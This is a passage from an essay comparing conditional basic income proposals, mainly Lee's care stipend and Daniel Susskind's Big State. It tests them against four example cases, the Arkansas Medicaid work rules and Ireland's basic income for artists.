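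### A salary or a supervised job

A salary can confer dignity by recognising work that economies usually ignore, but it also gives the worker an employer. A daughter who looks after her father unpaid can decide to skip their walk and watch television with him instead. If the state pays her by the hour, an official may want to know whether watching television counts as paid care.

Payment can spoil some kinds of service. Alcoholics Anonymous, which Lee mentions in both essays, has a rule against paying members to help other alcoholics, because the help comes from an equal who wants nothing in return. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that school pupils collecting for charity raised less if the researchers paid them a bonus of 1% of what they collected, using separate funds, than if they were unpaid. Pupils offered 10% raised more than those offered 1%, but no more than the unpaid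 pupils. Lee's stipend would be much more generous, so people might well do the work, but they might do it in a different spirit.

Lee replies that people would have a wide range of choices. Someone who dislikes care work, for example, could study or volunteer instead. This answers the fear that the state would push people into unsuitable work, and it makes the stipend far gentler than ordinary workfare. But officials would have to define and check each additional choice.

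### Who decides what counts

The British economist Anthony Atkinson faced this problem two decades before Lee. In 1996 he proposed a participation income, a basic income for everyone who takes part in society. People could qualify by working, looking for work, studying, caring for a child or frail adult, or volunteering for a recognised organisation. People too ill or disabled to take part would also qualify. In *Inequality* (2015) he suggested about 35 hours of activity a week.

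Atkinson liked basic income but added the condition because he thought voters would reject a payment to people who did nothing. His scheme would also be easier to administer than Lee's, because most people would qualify through jobs, which employers already record. Under Lee's scheme, almost everyone would qualify through activities that leave few records.

Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton objected in 2007 that a participation income cannot be inclusive, meaningful and practical to run at the same time, a problem they called a trilemma. In the example of the daughter and her father, the condition means little if officials accept her word. If they visit to check, the scheme becomes expensive and intrusive. If they count only hours that a college or charity can certify, she gets nothing.

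Germany has partly solved this problem. Its long-term care insurance pays people who are cared for by family or friends between €347 and €990 a month (2025 rates), depending on how much help an assessment finds they need. Nobody has to log hours, though advisers visit regularly. The method works because assessors can observe a person's need for care, so it would not work for volunteering. The payments are also much too small to be salaries.

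### Arkansas's experiment with conditions

In June 2018 Arkansas attached a condition much like Lee's to its Medicaid health insurance. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to complete 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activities, and report them online. Anyone who failed to meet the requirement for three months lost their insurance for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

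Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed residents and reported in 2019 that the uninsured share of the target age group had risen from 10.5% to 14.5%, and that employment had not increased. More than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about it. So most of those who lost their insurance had failed to do the paperwork, and there were hardly any idle people for the rule to push into activity.

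Lee's stipend would pay a salary, so people would have a strong reason to complete the paperwork, and the government would presumably advertise it. But someone who lost a password could also lose their whole income. States can reduce such mistakes by checking payroll records automatically, but this works badly for the care and volunteering that Lee wants to reward, even though it works well for jobs.

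States will soon test a similar 80-hour rule on a much larger scale. A 2025 federal law gives them until 1 January 2027 to impose it on most adults who gained Medicaid through its expansion under the Affordable Care Act, though the federal government can allow individual states until the end of 2028. Work, community service and at least half-time study will count. The Congressional Budget Office expected the rule to leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034. The law exempts people who care for a disabled relative or a child of 13 or under, whereas Lee would pay them, but both approaches require someone to establish who is a carer.

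### Paid carers and parents

A stipend would also affect paid caregivers. If it paid more than home care agencies do, aides would have good reason to leave for it. If it paid less, families might replace their aide with a stipend recipient who cost them nothing. The government could prevent this by raising aides' wages, and Lee called for better pay in such jobs in his 2020 article. He also cited a World Health Organization forecast that the world would be about 18 million health workers short by 2030. With a shortage that large, training and hiring people for ordinary care jobs might do more than creating a new category of half-official ones.

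Paying parents would be simpler, because a birth certificate and an address would be enough to verify most claims, and few parents would displace a paid worker such as a nanny. In May 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caixin published a proposal, similar to Lee's, to pay Chinese parents a salary. China already gives families 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, which is far less than a wage.

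### The four cases under Lee's scheme

The 52-year-old call-centre worker has nobody to care for and does not want to retrain, so he would have to do community service to get the stipend. Being a "hotline volunteer", which Lee's slides list among the jobs that need compassion, might suit him. A decent salary could replace most of his old wage, unlike Ford's $10,000. If he refused, he would have only whatever minimum income the government guaranteed.

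The woman caring for her father would gain the most, because the stipend would pay her for what she already does. She would have to prove she was caring for him, though. When he died, she would lose her income and have to find another approved activity while grieving, unless the rules gave her time.

The 19-year-old could earn a salary for finishing high school, two years before Ford's scheme would pay him anything. That incentive is perhaps too powerful. If studying paid better than an entry-level job, he might stay in education long after the courses had stopped helping him.

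An immigrant could do everything Lee asks, and she would have a stronger claim to a payment based on contribution than to one based on citizenship. But Lee has not said whether non-citizens would qualify. If they did, the government would be paying newcomers a salary to volunteer, which might be harder to defend to voters than letting them look for work.

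## Daniel Susskind's conditional basic income and Big State

Like Lee, Susskind would reward contributions that the labour market does not pay for, but in *A World Without Work* the payment is part of a larger plan he calls the Big State. Companies would still decide what to make, and the state would share out the income when wages no longer did so. He told King that he does not mean the twentieth-century kind of big state, in which officials tried to direct production from central offices.

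### What the Big State would do

Susskind wants to tax valuable capital wherever it is in the economy, and he counts people's skills as a form of capital. Workers whose skills stay valuable would pay more, as would the owners of machines and the large companies that profit most from them. He is not keen on a "robot tax", though he agrees with the idea behind it, which is to tax whatever becomes more valuable as automation spreads.

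Taxes alone would leave ownership in few hands, so Susskind would spread ownership too. In an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he compared this to mass education, which states have used for a century to spread skills. He suggests a Citizens' Wealth Fund that would hold stakes in valuable companies on citizens' behalf. He cites Norway's oil fund and the Alaska Permanent Fund as precedents. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, while Norway spends its fund's returns through the government budget.

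Susskind also wants the state to make up for the bargaining power that the remaining workers lose when employers need fewer people. The review in strategy+business mentions laws to shorten hours and raise pay. Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people, but higher pay would give employers another reason to automate.

Susskind wants a new regulator to limit the political power of large technology companies. Competition authorities study prices and profits, which reveal little about liberty or democracy. For example, a driverless car that cannot break the speed limit takes a choice away from its passenger, and biased software could keep a prisoner from getting parole. Susskind would staff the regulator with people trained in subjects such as moral philosophy. His wealth fund would complicate the regulator's work, because a government with large stakes in AI companies would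 lose money whenever the regulator restrained them.

Governments would also help people use their free time well. Susskind thinks many people know what a good job looks like but have no picture of a good life without one. His proposals for free time are the least developed part of his plan. In his New Statesman review, Anthony Seldon complained that the book barely mentions family, adult education, sport or volunteering.

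People might need less help from the state if machines made everything cheaper. Carlsson-Szlezak (2020), in *A World Without Work with Daniel Susskind*, pointed out that carmakers automated for decades without becoming hugely profitable, because much of the gain went to drivers as cheaper and better cars. Susskind admitted that he had not examined this systematically, but replied that education and health care have become more expensive, especially in the United States, and that low prices are little use to people without enough income. He is right about someone with no wage, but falling prices would reduce the payment that person needs.

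### Who would get the payment

Susskind would let each community that adopts a conditional basic income decide who belongs to it and what its members must contribute, and he names no amount. People with jobs would already contribute through their work and taxes, so he would ask for something else only from people who cannot.

His suggestions include artistic and cultural pursuits, political activities, education, household work and caring for others. He admits he finds it hard to know exactly what should count. He points to volunteering in Britain as a model. About 15 million people there volunteer regularly, roughly half as many as have jobs. The Bank of England's Andy Haldane valued their work at about £50 billion a year, similar to the output of the energy industry.

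Lee would pay a salary for such work. Susskind's payment is closer to Atkinson's participation income, because the activity entitles a person to a share of the country's income but does not set the size of that share.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has used the term "conditional basic income" for a narrower plan, proposed in 2017, to pay unemployed people to study so that they could return to work. Ng's plan suits an economy that has jobs for people with the right skills, whereas Susskind designed his for one with too few jobs.

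### The solidarity argument

Susskind begins with the fact that wages both give people an income and show that they are contributing their share. People who could work but have no job are expected to look for one.

A UBI would replace lost income but would not give people without jobs a way to show that they contribute, which Susskind calls the contribution problem. He fears that people who still worked and paid taxes would come to resent those who did neither, and that society would lose its sense of solidarity. He concludes that recipients should have to contribute in some other way.

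The evidence that unconditional payments cause resentment is mixed. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a UBI, but many of them may have objected to the cost. During the pandemic the British government paid up to 80% of the wages of almost 10 million employees who had been sent home. Susskind noticed no grievance among those still at work. He thinks people accepted the arrangement because they were facing the virus together, and doubts that they would accept it indefinitely.

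Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer. The state has paid it since 1982 without asking for anything in return, and it remains popular. Alaskans tend to see it as their share of the state's oil wealth, and few people think shareholders should have to volunteer before they collect a dividend. This is a difficulty for Susskind, because if his wealth fund made every citizen a part-owner of the economy, it would be odd to demand community service before paying them their share.

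Korinek (2022) gives an economic version of the case for conditions. Governments have a reason to encourage work if it benefits other people, for instance by making politics more stable, or if workers underestimate how much they themselves benefit. But Korinek suspects that in the long run society would do better to find other sources of those benefits.

### Why surfers should be fed

The best-known case against such conditions is "Why Surfers Should Be Fed", a 1991 article by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. John Rawls had argued that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim on public funds. Van Parijs replied that they do have a claim, even if surfing contributes nothing to anyone else.

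His argument depends on treating jobs as scarce assets. An island might have ten people and five jobs that pay $40,000 each, though any of the ten would do the work for $25,000. Each worker then earns $15,000 more than they would have accepted, because there are not enough jobs for everyone. If the island taxed away that extra $75,000 and divided it equally, each person would get $7,500. A surfer who lived on this money would be using a fair share of an asset that belongs to everyone, and would also leave a job free for somebody who wanted it.

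The British political theorist Stuart White objected in 1997 that people who willingly share in what others produce owe some productive effort in return, if they are able. This objection is strong while human effort produces most income, but it weakens as machines take over production, because someone who chooses not to work would then be living mostly on the output of technology that earlier generations developed. Susskind's condition is therefore easier to justify during the transition to a world with little work than after it.

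Susskind could accept all this and still want conditions. Unlike Van Parijs, who asks what people are owed, he asks what will hold a society together. Voters may refuse to fund a payment that philosophers consider just. But if that is the reason for the conditions, they should last only as long as voters insist on them.

### Outsiders and officials

Limiting the payment to members gives them a reason to keep their number small. Some Native American tribes share casino profits among their members, and a few have removed people from their rolls, which leaves more money for those who remain. A country with a generous basic income would face a similar temptation when it set its rules on immigration and citizenship.

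The solidarity argument is a weak reason to exclude migrants who contribute. If people resent those who take without giving, they should not object to an immigrant who works in a care home. Eligibility rules can also be looser, as in Alaska, where refugees and permanent residents qualify for the state's payment after living there for a full calendar year.

Another danger is that the state would decide which lives are worthwhile. Political activity is on Susskind's list, so officials might have to rule on whether campaigning against the government counts as a contribution. They could avoid such judgements by accepting almost anything, but the payment would then be close to a UBI with the added cost of checking what people do.

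Carlsson-Szlezak put a version of this objection to Susskind, saying that someone else would be defining what is meaningful for the recipients. Susskind answered that the community would direct part of people's spare time and they would use the rest as they like. His answer accepts some intrusion but limits it.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tried paying people for creative work, one of the contributions on Susskind's list. In 2022 the government began paying 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and used another 1,000 as a comparison group. Applicants had to show that they were working artists, for example through their earnings or membership of a professional body, but the government did not check how much work they produced afterwards.

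The consultancy Alma Economics evaluated the scheme for the government in 2025. It found that recipients earned over €500 a month more from their art and about €280 less from other work. It estimated that society gained €1.39 for every euro of net public cost, but most of that gain was a money value placed on the artists' improved well-being.

The pilot ended in early 2026. In February, the government announced a permanent successor with 2,000 places at the same weekly rate for three years. It planned to start payments before the end of the year.

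The scheme shows that a state can support cultural work without supervising it, if it checks people's occupation at the start. But this check would exclude a laid-off clerk who took up painting, and Susskind's payment is meant for people who have lost their occupation. A scheme for 2,000 people also cannot test solidarity across a whole country. About 17,000 people answered a government consultation on the scheme's future, and 97% wanted it to continue. Only 14% favoured choosing artists by lottery, while 47% preferred to choose by financial need. Even these supporters, who were probably keener on the arts than most voters, wanted the money to go to people with a particular claim to it.

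### Can one country tax capital?

The strategy+business review calls Susskind's imagined economy "insular and closed". That matters for the taxes he proposes, because companies can move profits abroad more easily than most workers can relocate. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

A company can assign its software to a subsidiary in Bermuda, but it cannot easily relocate a finished data centre, and its customers stay where they are. Britain taxes the local revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces at 2%. The tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, or roughly £15 for each British adult. A much higher rate would raise more, but companies would probably pass some of it on to customers, and the United States has threatened tariffs over such taxes.

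Countries can also act together, as more than 130 did in 2021 when they agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from the tax's main rules. Countries that only buy AI services have far less to tax than the United States, which is well placed to act alone because most leading AI companies are based there and it taxes its citizens wherever they live.

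A wealth fund avoids some of these problems because it can own shares in foreign companies, but it has to be enormous. Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $350,000 per Norwegian. If the government spent 3% of it a year, in line with its own rule, that would be about $10,000 a person. To pay every American adult the same amount at the same rate, the United States would need a fund of $90 trillion, which is more than the roughly $70 trillion that all the companies listed on its stock markets were worth at the time.

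The fund could start small and grow with the AI companies. But the government would first have to buy shares or require companies to hand some over, whereas Norway filled its fund with oil money.

### What AI company leaders proposed in 2026

Leaders of AI companies now support several of these ideas. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support for many workers. Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. This resembles Susskind's approach, but owners usually owe no capital gains tax until they sell their shares, so founders who never sold could avoid it for decades.

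OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments would not be enough on their own. He prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power to use or sell. Mureithi (2026) writes in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that Elon Musk wants the government to fund a "Universal High Income".

These statements make it harder to dismiss Susskind's plan as anti-business, but they commit the companies to very little. Amodei's proposal depends on job losses that have not happened yet, and a share of computing power would be worth only what someone would pay for it. Unlike Susskind, all three leaders ask nothing of the people who would receive the money.

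### Susskind's views since 2020

In the paperback preface to *A World Without Work*, dated September 2020, Susskind wrote that the pandemic had "proven that there is no credible alternative" to the Big State. Governments did show that they could pay millions of people quickly. But they borrowed the money, and Britain's scheme paid people a share of their wages in the hope that they would return to their jobs. These payments did not show whether voters would accept decades of high taxes to support people whose jobs had permanently disappeared.

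In his 2025 essay *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, Susskind considers a future in which machines are more productive than people at every useful task, and argues that some paid work would survive even then. He imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour of it would cost him a fortune in football income. Likewise, it can make sense to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people.

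People may also prefer a human for some tasks even when a machine does them better. Chess is popular even though computers easily beat the best players. Some people think certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, morally require a human judge.

Susskind doubts that any of this will guarantee a living. Wages for the remaining tasks could fall towards zero, and people's preferences could change as machines improve. He designed the conditional basic income for this situation, but in the essay he does not propose one or any other way to replace wages.

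He has also become more cautious about predicting a shortage of work. In the introduction to his 2020 book, he asks whether there will be enough work for everyone in the twenty-first century and answers "no". In an April 2026 lecture at Gresham College, also called *A World Without Work*, he said a general shortage of work was possible but not inevitable. For now he expects the main difficulty to be getting people into the jobs that exist, and he called education the best response.

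Susskind still gave the contribution problem a prominent place in that lecture. He said people spend a lot of time on how to share prosperity fairly and far less on "contributive justice", by which he means giving everyone a chance to contribute and to be seen doing so. He did not mention a basic income, with or without conditions.

Susskind's September 2026 book, *What Should My Children Do?*, is a guide to schooling, skills and careers. Murnane (2026) reports in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI* that Susskind argues no skills are future-proof and children should master the basics, including critical thinking. He also predicts that very capable AI could raise the value of care work, teaching, nursing and the arts, because people want a human to do this work.

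These are much the same activities he suggested as unpaid contributions in 2020. If the market came to pay well for them, fewer people would need a conditional basic income, and those who needed one would have fewer unpaid ways to earn it. Susskind has not withdrawn the proposal, but he now puts far more effort into explaining the problem it was meant to solve than into defending it.

### The four cases under Susskind's scheme

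The 52-year-old call-centre worker would have to contribute something, but he would have more choice than under Lee's scheme. He could join a choir or help a political campaign, if his community accepted these as contributions. Susskind also lists household work, but everyone would meet the condition if cooking their own dinner counted. Limits on working hours might also help him find the job he wants.

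The woman caring for her father would qualify at once for Susskind's conditional basic income, which would recognise her work without paying her a wage for it. She would probably receive the same amount as someone who volunteered for a few hours a week, even though she works much longer hours.

The 19-year-old could qualify by studying for his diploma. He could also qualify in other ways, so the payment would give him less incentive to finish school than Ford's supplement or Lee's salary would.

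Whether the immigrant qualified would depend on how her community defined membership. Under a rule like Alaska's, she could already qualify if she had the right to live there permanently. But American law makes most new permanent residents wait five years for the main federal benefits for poor people, and a similar rule would make her wait three more years. Until then, she could volunteer every day and get nothing, even though a citizen who did far less would get the full payment.
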